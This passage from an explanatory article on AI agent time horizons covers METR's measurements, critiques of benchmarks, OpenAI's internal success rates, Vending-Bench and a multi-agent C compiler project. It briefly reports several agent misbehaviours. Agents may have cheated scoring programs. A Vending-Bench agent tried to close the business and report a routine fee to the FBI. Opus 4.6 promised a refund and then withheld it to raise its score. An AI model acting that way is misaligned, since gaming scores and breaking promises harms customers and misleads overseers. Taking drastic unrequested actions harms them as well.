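where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% and 80% horizons given earlier imply a β of about 0.6. Each doubling of the task's length then multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5. By this curve, Opus 4.6 would complete about 74% of two-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

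The horizon measures a task's difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can run alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A task that takes a person 12 hours might therefore take an agent only two or three.

A full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which should take around a day but in practice takes at least one to two weeks. The software that runs the tasks breaks, and some tasks need repair. People also have to review any runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring program, and check that the model had enough tokens. Published horizons therefore come from runs that people looked after, although nobody helped the agent with the task itself.

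### The latest estimates

METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the highest given earlier, is at the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the number that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. If a task listed at ten hours would take a person 20, a model that solves it gets too little credit.

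The change of tasks also shows how much an estimate can move when the model stays the same. The brackets contain METR's confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon, 170 tasks | 50% horizon, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
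| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min (44 min to 2 h 24 min) | 1 h 41 min (58 min to 2 h 50 min) |

METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, which had a smaller effect. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. These differences are well inside the confidence intervals.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on which tasks are used. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones, and for models since 2024, it is 109 days with the old tasks and 89 days with the new ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones, which would change the trend even if the models were the same.

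Equal steps on METR's scale may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

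Lee estimates about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in December 2024. Most of that increase falls in the range where longer tasks were hardly any harder, so it probably overstates how much the models improved.

Fithian's result may also help in choosing segment length. If pieces of a job behave like METR's separate tasks, cutting five hours of work into half-hour pieces could make each piece much more manageable, while cutting half an hour into three-minute pieces would gain little. But nobody has tested this by cutting up the same tasks. METR's three-minute tasks are self-contained, whereas three minutes from the middle of a debugging job may make no sense without the rest.

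### Tasks that a program can't score

METR's tasks all have a clear goal and an automatic score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that this makes them a poor guide to real work. He quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes that the tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a mistake. He also objects that the people whose times set the scale were a very small and biased sample.

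The benchmark orders models consistently and covers work that companies do give to agents, such as the forty-module job with its test suite, so his conclusion that we learn almost nothing from it goes too far. But METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the whole result is judged instead of only the parts a program can score. For example, a converted module might pass every test and still be too confusing for the next developer to maintain.

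METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. It compares its time estimates to the time a new employee or a freelance contractor would need. Someone who already knows the program would need less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published a new METR evaluation with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but the models remain weaker where a task needs judgement. One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical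 arguments less well than people did.

These results fit with how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Whether results can be checked also matters when dividing a job into segments, because the safety of each segment depends on how reliable the check at its end is.

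Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on its own employees' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of general capability. This was a demanding test at one employer, and work below that standard can still save time, but the result shows that a model can score high on benchmarks without producing finished work that meets an employer's standard.

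### Success rates inside OpenAI

The unaided success rates given earlier for OpenAI's agents in October 2026 (46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours) cover very different kinds of work. The rates below come from OpenAI, TechRadar and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some are for specific tasks and others for broad categories, so they may overlap.

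| Work given to the agent | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Agents succeeded about three times as often at monitoring as at writing serving code. Doubling the length of a task lowered success only from 46% to 35%. Length may still explain part of the gap between the two kinds of work, because checking a training run is probably a shorter task than changing the serving software in a typical case.

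In September OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the sessions and left out those with uncertain outcomes. If those sessions failed more often than the others, the published success rates are too high.

The figure includes interventions of any size, from a one-line correction to a new plan. Even so, many of OpenAI's successful long tasks were several stretches of agent work with a person's input in between. In the forty-module job, a developer might notice after module 6 that the agent is using local time and tell it to use UTC. That correction serves much the same purpose as a check between segments, but it depends on someone happening to look.

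This also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement describes work under human direction, while the 35% figure covers tasks that agents completed alone.

OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and the company warns that the mix may have changed as the models improved. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will avoid hopeless requests, which raises the success rate, while those who trust the agents more may try more difficult ones, which lowers it. A rise from 23% to 46% therefore doesn't mean that agents in October would have solved twice as many of the March tasks.

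The agents also ran for much longer in total, but mostly in parallel. Average use rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, where an agent workday is eight hours of continuous running. That is almost 46 hours a day, which requires overlapping sessions. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

### The gap between benchmarks and real work

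Naam uses these figures to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress badly overstate what agents can do at work. He estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on 16-minute tasks, and Google's only on nine-minute tasks. Forecasts that extend METR's trend to the newest models give task lengths 33 and 41 times as great.

Those large ratios compare a workplace figure with a projection. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is almost nine hours, nearly three times the 80% horizon that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's forecasters projected that figure by assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's capability index, which was roughly true of the models METR had tested. If that relationship has weakened, the projection is wrong, but METR's measurements may still be accurate.

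A comparison of results from March 2026 doesn't need the projection. METR estimated that GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released that month, had a 50% success rate on tasks 5 hours 42 minutes long and an 80% success rate on tasks 54 minutes long. Fitting the same type of curve to OpenAI's two internal results for March gives task lengths of about 51 and 13 minutes, respectively. This assumes that the typical task in each band was at the band's geometric mean, about 2.8 hours for one and 5.7 hours for the other. METR's figures are between four and seven times as high.

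Differences in how each side counts human time could explain all of that. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the skilled but unfamiliar programmers whose times set METR's scale. Suppose a developer who wrote the date-handling code needs one hour to convert module 12, and a newly hired contractor needs six. METR would call this a six-hour task, while a company that estimates from its own staff's experience would call it a one-hour task. An agent with the same chance of success would look six times better on METR's scale.

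So the two sets of figures may conflict less than Naam suggests, but he is still right about what a manager should expect. A manager planning the forty-module job will probably estimate how long the company's own developers would take, and a METR horizon is too optimistic for that purpose.

Naam also argues from OpenAI's 80% success figures for June to October that real progress is much slower than forecast. The choice of 80% matters a great deal, because the same kind of curve drawn through OpenAI's October results gives about 2 hours 13 minutes for 50% success and 16 minutes for 80%.

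| Length of task at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed half of the time | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Completed 80% of the time | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% length grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is close to METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, but much slower than the 89 days since 2024. The 80% length hardly changed. These numbers are rough, because each curve rests on only two points and the 80% lengths lie far outside the range those points cover. But they agree with Naam's own estimate for October, and they suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones.

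For a chain of segments, the 80% figure is the more relevant of the two, but even 80% is low. Without checks, ten such segments would all succeed only about 11% of the time. Horizons at higher reliability would be more useful, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### When long runs break down

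Success rates don't show whether a failed agent came close or stopped making sense halfway through. Khanal and colleagues studied this in March 2026 with ten open models, 396 tasks and 23,392 episodes. The results differed considerably between domains, so no single curve of success against task length could describe all the tasks. With some models, behaviour collapsed in up to 19% of runs. Giving the agents a memory of earlier work didn't help.

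The study recommends splitting long tasks into shorter ones, but the researchers didn't run the split tasks. They based the advice on a projection from the measured success rates, which assumes that the parts are independent. In the forty-module job, that assumption is reasonable for the modules that only write log messages, but not for the final debugging.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) shows in more detail what a collapse is like. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. It orders stock from suppliers by email and sets the prices. Each day's work is easy, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens. The harness shows the model only about the last 30,000 tokens of the history and gives it places to store notes. No person intervenes, and the score is the value of the business at the end.

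The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while a person who tried the task once finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. In one failed run, the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived because its due date had come, but the goods were not there yet. When it couldn't find them, it decided that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the daily fee continued, it treated the charge as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

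All the models had runs that failed in similar ways, and the failures showed no clear connection with when the context window filled up. This is evidence against a full context window being the main cause. A wrong belief about the delivery was enough to make a run fail, and every later step built on that belief.

Andon Labs, which made the test, later released a harder version that covers a full simulated year and scores the final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about $5,000 in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 about $8,000 in February 2026. Newer models have since replaced both. The scores show a large improvement in keeping a business going, but the balance doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, which improved its score.

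### A compiler in two weeks

Large coding projects offer better ways to check agents' work than a bank balance does. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The project took two weeks and cost about $20,000 in model use. The 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

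The two-week project ran as nearly 2,000 much shorter sessions. A simple loop started a new session for each agent whenever its last one ended. Even if all 16 agents had worked around the clock, the average session could have lasted only about 2.7 hours. Each session began with an empty context, so the agent had to work out the state of the project from the code, tests and progress notes that earlier sessions had left.

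No agent managed the others. Each agent chose its next problem and claimed it by writing a small file to a shared folder, so that the others would choose something else. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one.

Running 16 agents in parallel stopped helping when they began to compile the Linux kernel, because compiling it was effectively one huge task. All of them ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having the harness compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in that selection, so different agents could search different files at the same time.

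Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he did a lot of work on the environment around it. He looked for good test suites, wrote checks and changed them when he saw the agents make a new kind of mistake. He kept the test output short so that it wouldn't fill the context, and sent the details to log files. Because the agents had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, he added a fast option that ran only a small sample.

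The compiler passed 99% of most test suites and could build several large programs. However, it relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisation turned off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

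A compiler is an unusually favourable case. Its behaviour is specified in detail, good tests already existed, and GCC could supply the right answer for any input. The forty-module job and the translation of Bun described at the start had some of the same advantages, since the original program showed what the converted code should do. In both projects, the work built up in files over days as individual agents started and finished.
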